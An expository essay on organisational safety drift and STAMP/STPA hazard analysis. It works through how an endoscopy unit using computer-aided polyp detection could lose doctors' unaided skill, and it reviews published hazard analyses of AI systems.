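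Another archetype, eroding goals, can occur without an accident. When safety falls short of a target, managers can improve safety or lower the target, and lowering the target is quicker and cheaper. Lowering it once makes it easier to lower again. A hospital whose doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients unaided could come to regard 25% as normal, and later 22%, without anyone deciding that patients should get worse examinations. Marais and Leveson recommend tying targets to an outside standard, so that lowering them is harder and more noticeable.

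Leveson concludes that a system can enter a high-risk state through a series of separate adaptations, without anyone deciding that it should. Her accident model, STAMP, is meant to account for this by treating safety as something people and machines have to keep controlling as conditions change.

### Simulating drift

Verbal theories of this kind can explain almost any accident, so it is useful to write the mechanism down exactly and see whether it produces drift. Morrison and Wears (2021) did this in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* using system dynamics, which represents the world as stocks and flows connected by feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath, and a flow fills or drains it. A balancing loop counteracts a change, while a reinforcing loop amplifies it.

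*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) explains Morrison and Wears's model, which simplifies Rasmussen's space to a single vertical line on which a higher position is safer. Pressure for efficiency pushes an organisation's operating point down the line, and pressure for safety pushes it up. The accident boundary is near the bottom. Nobody can locate it until an accident happens, so the organisation sets a warning line some distance above it. As the operating point approaches the warning line, the pressure for safety increases and pushes it back up. This balancing loop would by itself keep the organisation safe.

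But day-to-day work sometimes dips below the operating point, for instance when someone takes a shortcut. If a dip crosses the warning line and no accident follows, people work more safely for a while. They also see that no harm came of it, so they lower the line. The lower line reduces the pressure for safety, so the operating point sinks and later dips go deeper, which lowers the line again. Efficiency has a similar reinforcing loop. After a period of cheaper work without an accident, managers expect that level of efficiency and press for more. In Morrison and Wears's simulations, the organisation drifted as Rasmussen had described and ended up "flirting with the margin", at high risk of a catastrophic failure.

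Nizar and colleagues adapted the model to a shipping company, adding a loop in which overworked crews take shortcuts. They ran 100 simulations for each of several time spans. When managers ashore did not know about all the shortcuts, the company had an average of 0.40 accidents in a one-year run and 13.1 in a fifteen-year run. The rate was about 0.9 accidents a year from the second year onwards and changed little after that, so the simulated company seems to have reached the edge quickly and stayed there. When managers knew what crews were doing, there were about 40% fewer accidents in the longer runs, but the company still settled near the edge. The quantities have no real units and the researchers chose their values on theoretical grounds, so the figures cannot be applied to actual ships. The results suggest that better information can slow or limit drift without stopping it.

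Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, built a larger model of a company and its regulator. One of its stocks is *U*, the understanding of common failures:

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = L_F F - \frac{U}{T_f}$$

Here *F* is the number of failures per month and *L_F* is what people learn from each one. Understanding also drains away as people leave or forget, over a time *T_f* of 120 months. As people come to understand the common failures, they have fewer of them and so learn less. The regulator begins to trust the company and lets it reduce its capacity to stop a dangerous event from becoming a disaster. The industry also updates its safety standards more slowly. Meanwhile, the company gives up safety in pursuit of output:

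$$\text{drift rate} = \frac{P^{*} - P}{P^{*}} \cdot \frac{O}{T_d}$$

*O* is the safety of the company's operations, *P* is its productivity, *P*\* is the productivity that society wants from it, and *T_d* is 12 months. If productivity is 10% below what society wants, safety falls at a rate of about 10% a year, before counting anything that restores it. A disaster happens once the likelihood of a dangerous event exceeds the capacity to contain it.

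In the standard run, a whistleblower speaks out in month 52 and the disaster comes around month 63. In the supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, Bhardwaj and Akkermans varied the model's twelve most influential constants by 10% in either direction. This changed the disaster's timing or size, but it always came within the ten simulated years. Making the company as safe as possible at the start only slowed the drift. No disaster occurred within ten years if the regulator was much less cooperative, or if whistleblowers were ready to speak out so early that they did so six times.

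Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose the constants to make the model behave like the Alaska Airlines case, so the match is not independent evidence for the theory. The equations are also crude. Productivity depends only on how often common failures occur, so the simulated company gains nothing from the safety it gives up. The two models do establish that ordinary reactions to success are enough to produce drift, even if nobody is reckless. If that is right, starting with excellent doctors gives an endoscopy unit more time but does not protect it from drift.

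### When the decline is itself the loss

All of these theories describe a slow approach to a sudden accident. The thread on the Alaska aircraft wore down over years but harmed no passengers until it gave way. By contrast, an endoscopist's declining skill leaves patients worse off from the beginning. If a doctor's unaided detection rate falls from 28% to 26%, two patients in every hundred go home with an adenoma that the doctor would once have found. No sharp boundary separates safe rates from unsafe ones, so somebody has to set the lowest acceptable rate.

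An accident also tends to correct the drift that led to it. In Bhardwaj and Akkermans's model, safety improves sharply after the disaster because the whole industry re-examines its practices. Even a near miss has some effect in Morrison and Wears's model. But people don't recognize an overlooked polyp as a near miss, so little would oppose the pressures for speed and ease, and the decline could go further than it would in an airline.

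These theories may be too pessimistic. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found about as many polyps after months with CADe as before, so doctors do not always give in to the pressure to relax. They may keep searching carefully out of habit or professional pride. Researchers in another school of safety research, high reliability theory, study how organisations resist drift, but mostly in places where everyone knows that a mistake could be disastrous.

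The cases of drift also mainly involve practices, such as how often mechanics grease a screw. An airline could restore the old interval with a memo, but a hospital cannot restore a lost skill that way. The model by Bhardwaj and Akkermans comes closest to this problem because its stock of understanding shrinks unless experience replenishes it. A model of deskilling would need a similar stock for each doctor's ability, replenished by unaided practice.

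Dependence fits the theories much better. The unit might come to rely on CADe through a series of steps, such as packing its schedule more tightly, that are each sensible and harm nobody while the software works. Together they leave the unit in a position where an ordinary outage could do serious damage, much as the ferry company's savings left its ship vulnerable at Zeebrugge. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes the same pattern. Gradual disempowerment fits less well. The pressure for efficiency in Rasmussen's model helps explain why firms would hand decisions to AI, but the model has no boundary that corresponds to a gradual loss of human influence.

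### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that supporters of normal accident theory, which holds that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, criticized an earlier theory of drift, arguing that anyone can find drift after a crash. Investigators already know the outcome, so they pick out the steps that led to it. They seldom study the airlines that extended their maintenance intervals and never crashed, although an extension can be reasonable. In 1985, for example, Alaska Airlines did heavy checks every 2,500 hours, while the manufacturer asked for a wear check on the screw only every 3,600. Without counting the airlines that extended their intervals safely, nobody can say how dangerous such extensions are.

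Scott Snook studied an incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, and proposed the idea of practical drift, a growing gap between written procedures and what people do. An inspector can look for such a gap before anything goes wrong. That check would not have been enough at Alaska Airlines, because the airline had also lengthened the written maintenance intervals.

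Leveson replies more convincingly that the direction of drift is predictable even if the date of the accident is not, so an organisation can choose leading indicators in advance, meaning measurements that show risk rising before a loss occurs. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this argument to AI. Alaska's mechanics already had such an indicator, because they measured the play between the nut and the screw in thousandths of an inch, which showed directly how far the thread had worn. But nobody required them to keep the figures, and even the manufacturer had not asked to see them. In 1997 the play on the aircraft that later crashed was exactly at the permitted limit. After a more favourable second reading, the airline put the aircraft back into service without replacing any parts. Several years of records might have revealed the wear, although the readings varied so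 widely that the trend could have been hard to see.

This reply works only if people pick the right quantity and its meaning stays the same. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes why this is difficult in software. A monitoring system may fail to distinguish a safe trade-off from growing danger, and engineers may redesign the software so often that the monitoring is out of date before a rare failure occurs. Hospitals would face a similar problem whenever they bought new cameras or a new release of CADe.

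The hindsight objection is weaker for deskilling, though. An airline that extends a maintenance interval may never have an accident as a result, so calling the extension dangerous is a prediction. But if doctors working without AI find fewer adenomas than they used to in comparable patients, and they still sometimes have to work without it, the harm has already begun.

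## How does a STAMP hazard analysis treat a gradual harm?

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem. People and machines keep a system within safe limits, and losses follow when nobody sets the right limits or nobody enforces them. Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* sets out the full model, which rests on safety constraints, a hierarchy of control, and process models.

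A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold for the system to stay safe. Leveson gives the example of an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control unchanged if anything went wrong. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the reactor already held catalyst and the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low flow, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part had worked as specified, but the design lacked a constraint requiring the computer to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

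Constraints come from several levels. A regulator sets rules for an airline, the airline sets procedures for its pilots, and the pilots control the aircraft. Each level needs feedback on whether the level below is keeping to the constraints. The control structure maps these levels, with control actions going down and feedback coming up.

A process model is a controller's picture of the thing it controls (the controller may be a person or a computer). A thermostat needs a model with only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large one. Accidents often happen because the model is wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed only that a valve had been signaled to close, but the valve was stuck open.

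STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns these ideas into a procedure for finding hazards in advance. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and write scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. An invented endoscopy unit is enough to show how the steps work, though a real one would have its own division of duties and its own figures.

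### The loss and the hazard

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as involving something of value to stakeholders, who decide which losses are unacceptable. For the endoscopy unit, the loss is a cancer that a doctor missed, or could have prevented by removing an adenoma, when computer-aided detection (CADe) was absent or wrong.

This definition does not require a sudden accident. Leveson's earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), defined an accident more narrowly, as an "undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss". That wording covers a single missed adenoma, which is an event, but not a doctor's declining skill. The 2018 handbook says "event or condition" instead, so a gradual decline counts in its own right.

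A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. Analysts look for states that the people running the system can prevent. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind direction, so for them the hazard is a release of radioactive material. The endoscopy unit has little control over whether CADe breaks down or whether a patient's polyp is of a type that the software recognises poorly, but it has much more control over how well its doctors search. The hazard is therefore that doctors examine patients while their unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) is below a set floor, say 25%.

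Under this definition, the hazard can be present for months while CADe works perfectly and no patient is harmed. Analysts who looked only for failures would start with the day the software breaks down, after the doctors have already lost their skill.

Analysts get the safety constraint by stating the opposite of the hazard, which is that every doctor who examines patients must be able to find adenomas in at least 25% of them without CADe. They also add a second constraint that if a doctor's unaided rate falls below 25%, the unit must notice and protect patients until the rate recovers.

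### Who is responsible for unaided skill?

The control structure shows who could enforce these constraints. In a simplified unit, it might look like this.

| Controller | Means of control | Usual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Steers the tube, decides where to look and what to remove | The picture, CADe's boxes, laboratory results |
| Head of unit | Schedules examinations, training and practice | Overall detection rates, waiting times |
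| Hospital | Sets budgets and targets, buys the software | Number of patients examined, complaints |
| Vendor | Supplies the software, updates and instructions | Fault reports, usage data |
| Regulator | Approves the software, sets reporting rules | Trial results, reports of malfunctions |

CADe only advises the doctor, but Leveson counts such software as controlling the process indirectly, because people act on its advice. The doctor now needs a process model of the software as well as one of the bowel, including which polyps CADe tends to miss. Leveson argues that people who supervise a computer almost always need more skill and knowledge than before, contrary to the common belief that they need less training.

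According to Leveson, a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out its state. None of the five controllers has all four for doctors' unaided skill. Doctors can search more carefully, but they seldom learn what they have missed. The head of unit can schedule practice without the software, but has no target for unaided detection and no separate figures for it. The vendor and the regulator know how well CADe finds polyps, but can infer little from that about how well doctors would do without it.

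Each of them might reasonably assume that someone else is handling the problem. Leveson describes a steelworks where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal broke, nobody fixed it because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to do so. In the endoscopy unit, the head decides how doctors spend their time, so the head is the natural person to be responsible for their unaided skill, but cannot do this without data from the hospital.

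### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas list four types and say there can be no others. The table gives an example of each for the head of unit's decisions about unaided practice, which means colonoscopies on real patients with CADe switched off.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The head schedules no unaided practice for doctors who otherwise always use CADe |
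| Given | The head schedules unaided practice for a doctor whose rate is already below 25%, with no colleague watching |
| Mistimed | The head schedules unaided practice only once a doctor's rate has fallen below 25% |
| Wrong length | The head ends unaided practice after one good year, though doctors go on using CADe |

Analysts have to state the context of an action because the same action can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. Practising without CADe protects future patients by preserving the doctor's skill, but it may harm the patient being examined. In the Polish study, the detection rate was about three percentage points higher with CADe on than with it off. If CADe accounted for the whole difference, then in about three of every hundred practice colonoscopies the doctor would miss an adenoma that they would have found with CADe. The unit could reduce this risk by having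 a colleague watch CADe's output on a second screen and speak up if the doctor passed over an area it had marked.

The other controllers can also act unsafely. A doctor may pass a fold without looking behind it because no box has appeared. The vendor may release an update that changes which polyps CADe detects without telling the hospitals that use it.

Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, these actions all stay on the list even though CADe usually catches what a tired doctor overlooks, because STPA assumes the worst conditions. In their main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage on landing. They list this failure even though the pilots can brake by hand, because the pilots may not react in time. Assuming the worst suits deskilling, in which two defences can weaken together while each still seems to make up for the other.

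### A loss in which every part works as designed

The last step is to explain why an unsafe control action might happen. Suppose the unit's doctors use CADe in every examination. The software marks polyps as accurately as its vendor promised, and the hospital's computer calculates detection rates correctly. The head of unit reviews these rates every three months, as hospital policy requires. The doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before CADe and now find them in 31%. The head concludes that they are doing well and schedules no unaided practice.

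But over the same period their unaided rate has fallen to 22%, and no report shows it because the unit never works without CADe. When the hospital then switches the software off for a day of planned maintenance, the unit examines 20 patients and finds adenomas in about one fewer than it would have before CADe. That difference is too small to notice, so even a day without CADe does not correct the head's process model.

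As at the chemical plant, nobody in this scenario has broken a rule and no part has failed. The feedback is accurate, but it measures the doctor and the software together, and the head takes it as a measure of the doctor alone. Leveson and Thomas list "correct but misleading" information among the causes of accidents. Their example is a sensor that reports a wheel speed of zero because the wheels have locked, while the aircraft is still sliding along the runway. Leveson states the general principle that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Reviewing the same figures more often would therefore not help the head.

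Scenarios must also cover control actions that are given but not carried out. For example, the head might schedule a morning of unaided practice, but doctors who are running late might switch CADe back on. If the hospital does not record when the software is on, the head will believe the practice took place.

From the unsafe control actions and scenarios, the analysts derive constraints for each controller:

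- The hospital must record whether CADe was on during each colonoscopy and report unaided results separately.
- The head of unit must schedule unaided practice for every doctor from the day CADe arrives, and continue it for as long as the unit uses the software.
- A colleague must watch whenever a doctor whose rate is below 25% works unaided.
- The vendor must warn hospitals before an update changes which polyps CADe marks, and the regulator must make this a condition of approval.

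Doctors could have thought of most of this without STPA. Van de Sande and colleagues had already called for separate records and unaided practice. The analysis adds a named person or body responsible for each measure, and the reasoning that connects each measure to a loss. If somebody later proposes to cancel the practice sessions to save money, that reasoning shows what they were for.

### Leading indicators

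Leveson expects constraints to lapse, so in the last stage of the analysis she asks how each control could degrade over time and what would reveal it. To detect the degradation, she proposes a particular kind of leading indicator, a warning sign that an assumption behind the safety design is false, weak or becoming less valid.

Companies have often looked for indicators that suit any organisation. Oil and chemical firms, for example, have tried maintenance backlogs and counts of minor incidents. Leveson finds that these general measures have not worked particularly well. In endoscopy, the equivalents might be counts of complaints or torn bowel walls, and neither would show that doctors were missing more polyps.

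She illustrates her alternative with the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would obey it even if a controller on the ground told them otherwise, and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had not trained its pilots to do this for a long time. Safety also depended on the assumption that two controllers would be on duty, but the centre had been operating with only one at night. Anyone who checked either assumption could have seen the danger before the collision, but apparently no one did.

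For each indicator, Leveson and Thomas want a record of the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it turns out to be false. Three indicators for the endoscopy unit might be:

| Assumption | Measurement | When | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors do the practice that the head schedules | Colonoscopies per doctor with CADe off | Monthly | Free more time for practice |
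| The practice keeps their skill above the floor | Share of polyps each doctor spots in a set of recorded examinations without boxes | Every six months | More practice, with a colleague watching |
| Doctors catch what CADe misses | Share of removed adenomas that CADe had not marked | Every three months and after each update | Review recordings to find out why the share has changed |

Doctors are tested on recordings because their unaided ADR is slow to measure. A doctor who does ten unaided colonoscopies a month needs ten months to reach a hundred, and even then a measured rate of 25% would be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 34%. Testing on recordings is faster because every doctor sees the same polyps, but it does not measure how well a doctor steers the tube or exposes the bowel wall. The share of adenomas that CADe had not marked would fall if doctors stopped searching for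 themselves, but also if the software improved, so a change is a reason to investigate.

Some checks are needed only after particular events, which Leveson calls signposts. In her pacemaker example, the designers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while someone programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, and the original safety analysis no longer held. The endoscopy unit's analysis might likewise assume that its doctors trained before CADe existed. The arrival of the first doctor who has never worked without CADe would then be a signpost, as would new cameras or the retirement of the person who teaches unaided searching.

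Leveson and Thomas prefer to enforce an assumption by design where possible. For example, the unit's booking system could reserve practice sessions automatically. They also want organisations to prepare for an assumption to fail. The unit might plan to examine fewer patients on days when CADe is down. Organisations need to settle their responses in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome signs. Leveson and Thomas suggest that someone independent of the managers under pressure may have to do the monitoring. In the endoscopy unit, that would mean someone other than the head, who also has to shorten the waiting list.

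The same procedure can address dependence. The hazard would be that the unit cannot run a normal day's examinations without CADe, and the indicator could be the number of appointments it must cancel or postpone on a planned day without the software. Such a day would reveal dependence even if every doctor had kept their skill, because it also tests the unit's schedule and staffing.

### What the analysis leaves open

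The exercise shows that STAMP can cover a slow harm, because its definition of loss does not require a sudden event and its hazards can be states that last for months. STPA also identified the invented unit's two main weaknesses: nobody was responsible for unaided skill, and nobody received figures on it. The unit's head could correct both before any patient was harmed.

But the analysis does not show how fast skill would decline. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure cannot be run as a simulation. In their braking example, the brakes must engage within a certain number of seconds after landing, and they leave that number for engineers to fill in later. The endoscopy unit would need a similar figure for how many months a doctor can go without practice, and the colonoscopy studies do not provide it.

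Leveson has partly filled this gap by combining STAMP with system dynamics, the stock-and-flow method behind the simulations of drift. She and her colleagues used the combination to model how safety controls had weakened over time in Walkerton, Canada, where bacteria contaminated the town's water supply. Someone could build a similar model of an endoscopy unit, but its forecast would be only as accurate as its figures for how quickly doctors lose and regain skill.

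STPA also provides no way to choose the floor. Leveson and Thomas leave it to stakeholders to decide what is unacceptable, and in endoscopy the stakeholders have different interests. Patients would want a high floor. The hospital would have to set aside practice time to maintain it, and doctors may find fewer adenomas during that time. To weigh these interests, the unit would need to know how many cancers each percentage point of detection prevents and how much practice is needed to preserve that point. Tying the floor to an outside standard, as Marais and Leveson recommend for safety targets, would make it harder to lower later but would not show how high it should be.

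Any floor also misses some of the harm, since a doctor whose unaided rate falls from 28% to 26% is still above a floor of 25%. The unit could add a constraint on how far the rate may fall, but somebody would still have to decide how large a fall to tolerate.

### Leveson's case against probabilities

Leveson deliberately designed STPA not to estimate how likely a loss is. She has several objections to the usual alternative, probabilistic risk assessment, which assigns a probability to each failure that could contribute to an accident and combines these probabilities into an overall figure.

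Analysts often treat failures as independent even when the failures share a cause. In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, while the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation. Years of cost-cutting had undermined all these defences, so multiplying separate probabilities for their failures would have made the disaster look wrongly like a rare coincidence.

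Probabilities also tend to cover countable failures and omit design mistakes. Leveson describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. An extensive assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail at once. But the indicator light showed only that power had reached the first valve, not that the valve had opened. When the first valve stayed shut, the operator saw the light and did not use the backup, and there was an explosion. Leveson argues that if the analysts had known about the wiring, the right response would have been to fix it, and a probability would have been no use.

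She adds that software and people do not fail at random in the way the calculations require, and that data from older systems may not apply to new ones. When analysts lack data, they guess, and others are less likely to challenge the guess because it is a number. In her experience, project teams often dismiss plausible hazards as too unlikely to matter.

Her point about independence applies to endoscopy. Suppose that CADe misses 10% of adenomas and an unaided doctor misses 25%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 2.5%. But if both tend to miss the same flat, pale growths, the figure could be as high as 10%, four times as many. Multiplying the two miss rates would be even less reliable if doctors searched less because they trusted the software.

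However, this is an objection to a bad calculation, and a hospital could do a better one by having experts review recordings and count the adenomas that both the doctor and CADe missed. That would not require assuming independence. The lack of data is also a weaker objection here than in the industries Leveson mostly writes about. A nuclear plant may never have had the accident its engineers fear, but an endoscopy unit does thousands of examinations and can count the results. A doctor's detection rate may change over time, which is a reason to keep measuring it.

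The hazard in the worked example is a detection rate below 25%, so an analyst who refuses to estimate the probability of a missed cancer still has to use an observed frequency to say when the unit is in danger. Leveson's objections remain strong for events that nobody can count this way, such as the vendor withdrawing its product or a future manager cancelling the practice sessions.

Doing without probabilities also makes it harder to set priorities. A hospital that can afford either more unaided practice or more appointments cannot tell from a list of everything that could go wrong which would prevent more cancers. Leveson and Thomas let analysts rank losses by importance and attach likelihoods to leading indicators if they wish, but they report better results from the judgement of people who know the system. They also cite research showing that people judge the likelihood of unusual events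 badly. Leaving out the number does not correct this, and it makes the judgement harder to check afterwards. It makes more sense to search for scenarios without probabilities, so that nobody discards one for seeming unlikely, and then use measured frequencies to decide how much to spend on preventing each.

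## What have hazard analyses of AI found, and where do they fall short?

Researchers have applied STPA to a range of AI systems, including an alarm for sick newborns and a tool that helps decide who gets welfare benefits. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* applies the method to another kind of cancer screening, and *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to software that learns by trial and error. Several of the studies below describe harms that build up gradually, though none focuses mainly on deskilling.

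In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed three systems. In the Netherlands, developers were designing software to warn doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies before the doctors suspected it. In Canada, researchers were developing software to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. The third system was the image generator, which some artists use to sketch the scenes of a video. The team drew nine control diagrams, covering stages from data collection to everyday use, and found that STPA's steps needed few changes.

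The hazard analyses listed losses well beyond injury. For the sepsis alarm, the losses included the doctor's reputation as well as the baby's life. For the insulin software, they included the patient's comfort and autonomy, and for image generators they included "loss of creativity", the closest of these to deskilling. But such losses are easier to name than to analyse. The worked examples for image generators concern badly set filters and false information in the finished video, and do not explain how an artist might become less creative. To explain that, an analyst would need a hazard that somebody could observe, and creativity has no measure equivalent to the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

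Rismani and colleagues also found that a tool's place in the control structure depends on the rules for using it. A doctor who is allowed to ignore the sepsis alarm controls how it is used, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alarm, the software constrains the doctor. Computer-aided detection (CADe) could come to constrain doctors in the same way if a hospital began asking them to explain every box they dismissed.

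The team argues that STPA can track hazards over time because analysts can update the diagrams as the software and its users change. That is plausible, but two of the three systems were still in development, so they had no history of use to track.

### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

Avola is a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, using rules its developers translated from the law. The city lists it in its public register of algorithms. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) analysed Avola using STPA. They worked with four municipal staff, two people from the ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of the eight each added to a map of the system. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the rest of the analysis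 themselves.

One of the losses they identified, a decline in the tool's performance, is a slow harm. Citizens who think a decision is wrong can complain, and each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible. If nobody adds the complaints up, a recurring error can look like a series of unrelated cases, and nobody asks the developers to correct it. The researchers did not establish that this had happened, but they found that the city's impact assessment gave no error rate, on the grounds that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

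Another scenario concerns the caseworkers, who make the final decision. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register does not show the conditions they work under. They may be short of time, and they may have to justify in writing any decision that departs from Avola's recommendation. Agreeing would then be less work than disagreeing, and a caseworker who nearly always agreed would get little practice at judging cases alone.

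### Dependence as a reason not to act

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of reasons why people might fail to control a system that contains AI. One reason is dependence, where the people in charge may recognise that they should take the AI offline but leave it running because the organisation's income or an essential service relies on it. Powerful investors may also object, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project.

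Suppose an update makes CADe worse at marking flat polyps. The vendor reports the problem immediately, and the head of the endoscopy unit understands it. But the day's appointments are scheduled at the pace CADe allows, and the younger doctors have never worked without it, so the head leaves it on. Better feedback would not help, because the head already has the relevant facts. Leaving the software on may be the right choice for that day's patients if the doctors would miss more polyps without it. The unit made its mistake earlier, by letting itself become unable to stop using the software.

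Barrett and colleagues also describe organisations relaxing safeguards after a period without incidents that may have been luck. Like Leveson, they expect controls to degrade over time, so they recommend regular audits, and a review whenever the system changes, to pick up weak signs of trouble before control is lost. Their worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. The study therefore gives good reasons to expect that dependence will stop people from acting, but no evidence of how often it does.

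### Small adjustments in the same direction

With another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look for problems that ordinary variation in work can cause when nothing has failed. They divide the work into functions, such as booking patients or searching the bowel, and record what each function needs from the others, including its inputs, resources and time. They then ask what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

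Suppose a nurse in the endoscopy unit also watches the screen, so that a visible polyp goes unnoticed only if CADe, the doctor and the nurse all miss it. The unit's head then gives the nurse a few other tasks during the examination to save time. The doctor moves the tube slightly faster. The vendor makes the software a little less sensitive because doctors complained that false boxes slow them down. Each change looks minor, but if the nurse, the doctor and the software each miss 20% more polyps, and their misses are independent, the number of polyps that all three miss rises by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

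Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied FRAM, STPA and a third method to a generic AI company that uses AI agents to write its own software. Their FRAM analysis suggested that small adjustments made under the same pressures can erode safety margins even when no part fails. Rasmussen had described such drift in general terms, and analysts can use FRAM to look for it in a particular workplace.

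However, FRAM needs data on how people do their work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents about how the work is meant to be done. They could show how margins might erode but could not confirm that any had. A hospital could collect such data by having someone observe examinations, although doctors might search more carefully when watched.

### When nobody is in charge

Every system described so far has people who could control it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not yet fully address systems with no single controller, which is the usual situation when a harm spreads across a whole society.

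If every hospital in a country trains its new endoscopists with CADe and assumes it can hire a teacher of unaided searching from elsewhere if it ever needs one, eventually there will be none left to hire. No hospital controls the national supply of these teachers, but a health ministry or professional body could protect it by requiring trainees to learn without the software. An STPA of the whole country would put that body at the top of the control structure and show that it currently has neither the duty nor the data to act.

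In a case like this, the missing controller is a useful finding. Analysts can look for such gaps with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), the third method that Carlucci and colleagues used. They read the documents that describe how a system is supposed to run. If they find a control action with nobody assigned to it, they record the gap rather than guess who carries it out. They then ask whether somebody is doing the job anyway.

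The problem is harder when no existing body has enough power. Suppose firms around the world stop training junior staff because AI does junior work more cheaply. A firm that keeps training them bears the cost, and its competitors can hire the people it trained. No government can set a rule for every country, and each may hesitate to burden its own firms. An analyst can add an international regulator to the diagram but cannot give it authority. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is largely a problem of this kind.

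Barrett and colleagues consider a similar worry about AI too advanced for anyone to control. They answer that a model can still be valuable if designers learn from it that their system would be uncontrollable and decide not to build it. This is a good answer when there are designers to persuade, but nobody designed the world's labour market, and the firms competing in it cannot choose not to build it.

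STPA also represents competition poorly. Rismani and colleagues concede that it describes every relationship as control and feedback, which leaves little room for joint decisions or social influence. A hospital may buy CADe because neighbouring hospitals have it, although none of them controls the others. An analyst can list this pressure among the reasons for an unsafe decision, but estimating its effect on all the hospitals would require a different kind of model, such as the simulations of drift or an economic model of competing firms.

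### Different analysts and different losses

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They state this as a caveat and did not measure it. Differences of this kind appeared on a small scale in the Dutch workshops, where everyone began with the same draft map. Civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments. Municipal staff added the political bodies above them, from the city's aldermen to the national parliament. Ombudsman staff added counsellors and youth support organisations, but mostly used the map to ask questions. The workshops do not show how much analysts would differ without a shared draft. A direct test would be to have several teams analyse the same system and compare the hazards they find.

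Such differences could easily lead an analyst to miss a slow harm. An analyst employed by a CADe vendor might include only the software and the doctor who uses it. Even a careful analysis of those two would leave out the retirement of the last person able to teach unaided searching.

Carlucci and colleagues defend these methods on the grounds that they let others inspect an analyst's judgements. Anyone who thinks the boundary is too narrow can see where it lies and object. This helps only if people with other interests see the analysis, which is a reason to involve them early, as de Troya and colleagues did. Merging everyone's contributions produced a fuller map, but merging cannot settle disagreements about what matters.

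People may also disagree about what counts as a loss. Engineers have mostly used STPA where this was clear, as with aircraft crashes. Rismani and colleagues found no such consensus about AI, so they treated every potential harm as valid. They argue that having to name the losses at the start makes people discuss which harms to prevent first.

The discussion may not end in agreement. Barrett and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective one can always meet a short list of fairness conditions. They suggest that people with different values may therefore have no fair way to settle on one set of safety constraints. This overstates the difficulty, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, and particular disputes may still be soluble. For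 example, patients, doctors and managers all want fewer missed cancers, and mainly have to settle how much practice time that is worth.

Some disputes are about whether a change counts as a loss at all. Van de Sande and colleagues would call some of the change in doctors' unaided detection "skill reallocation", while a patient whose hospital has no CADe might call it a loss. Analysts can use STPA to record both views and show which constraints follow from each, but someone with authority still has to choose between them.

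### Mistaking the analysis for safety

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to treat passing it as proof that the system is safe. An analysis is valid only within the boundary its analysts chose, and Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard. Rismani and colleagues add that someone could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design or reassure outsiders.

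The Avola case shows how easily paperwork can reassure people. The public register stated that the city had completed two impact assessments but gave no results for either. The researchers had to obtain one of the assessments to find out that it contained no error rate. These documents were not STPA reports, but a city could also announce that it had completed an STPA without publishing the results.

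False reassurance is especially dangerous with slow harms. If an aircraft crashes, everyone learns that its safety analysis was incomplete. But a hospital that analysed CADe thoroughly and then stopped measuring unaided detection might never find out that its analysis was wrong.

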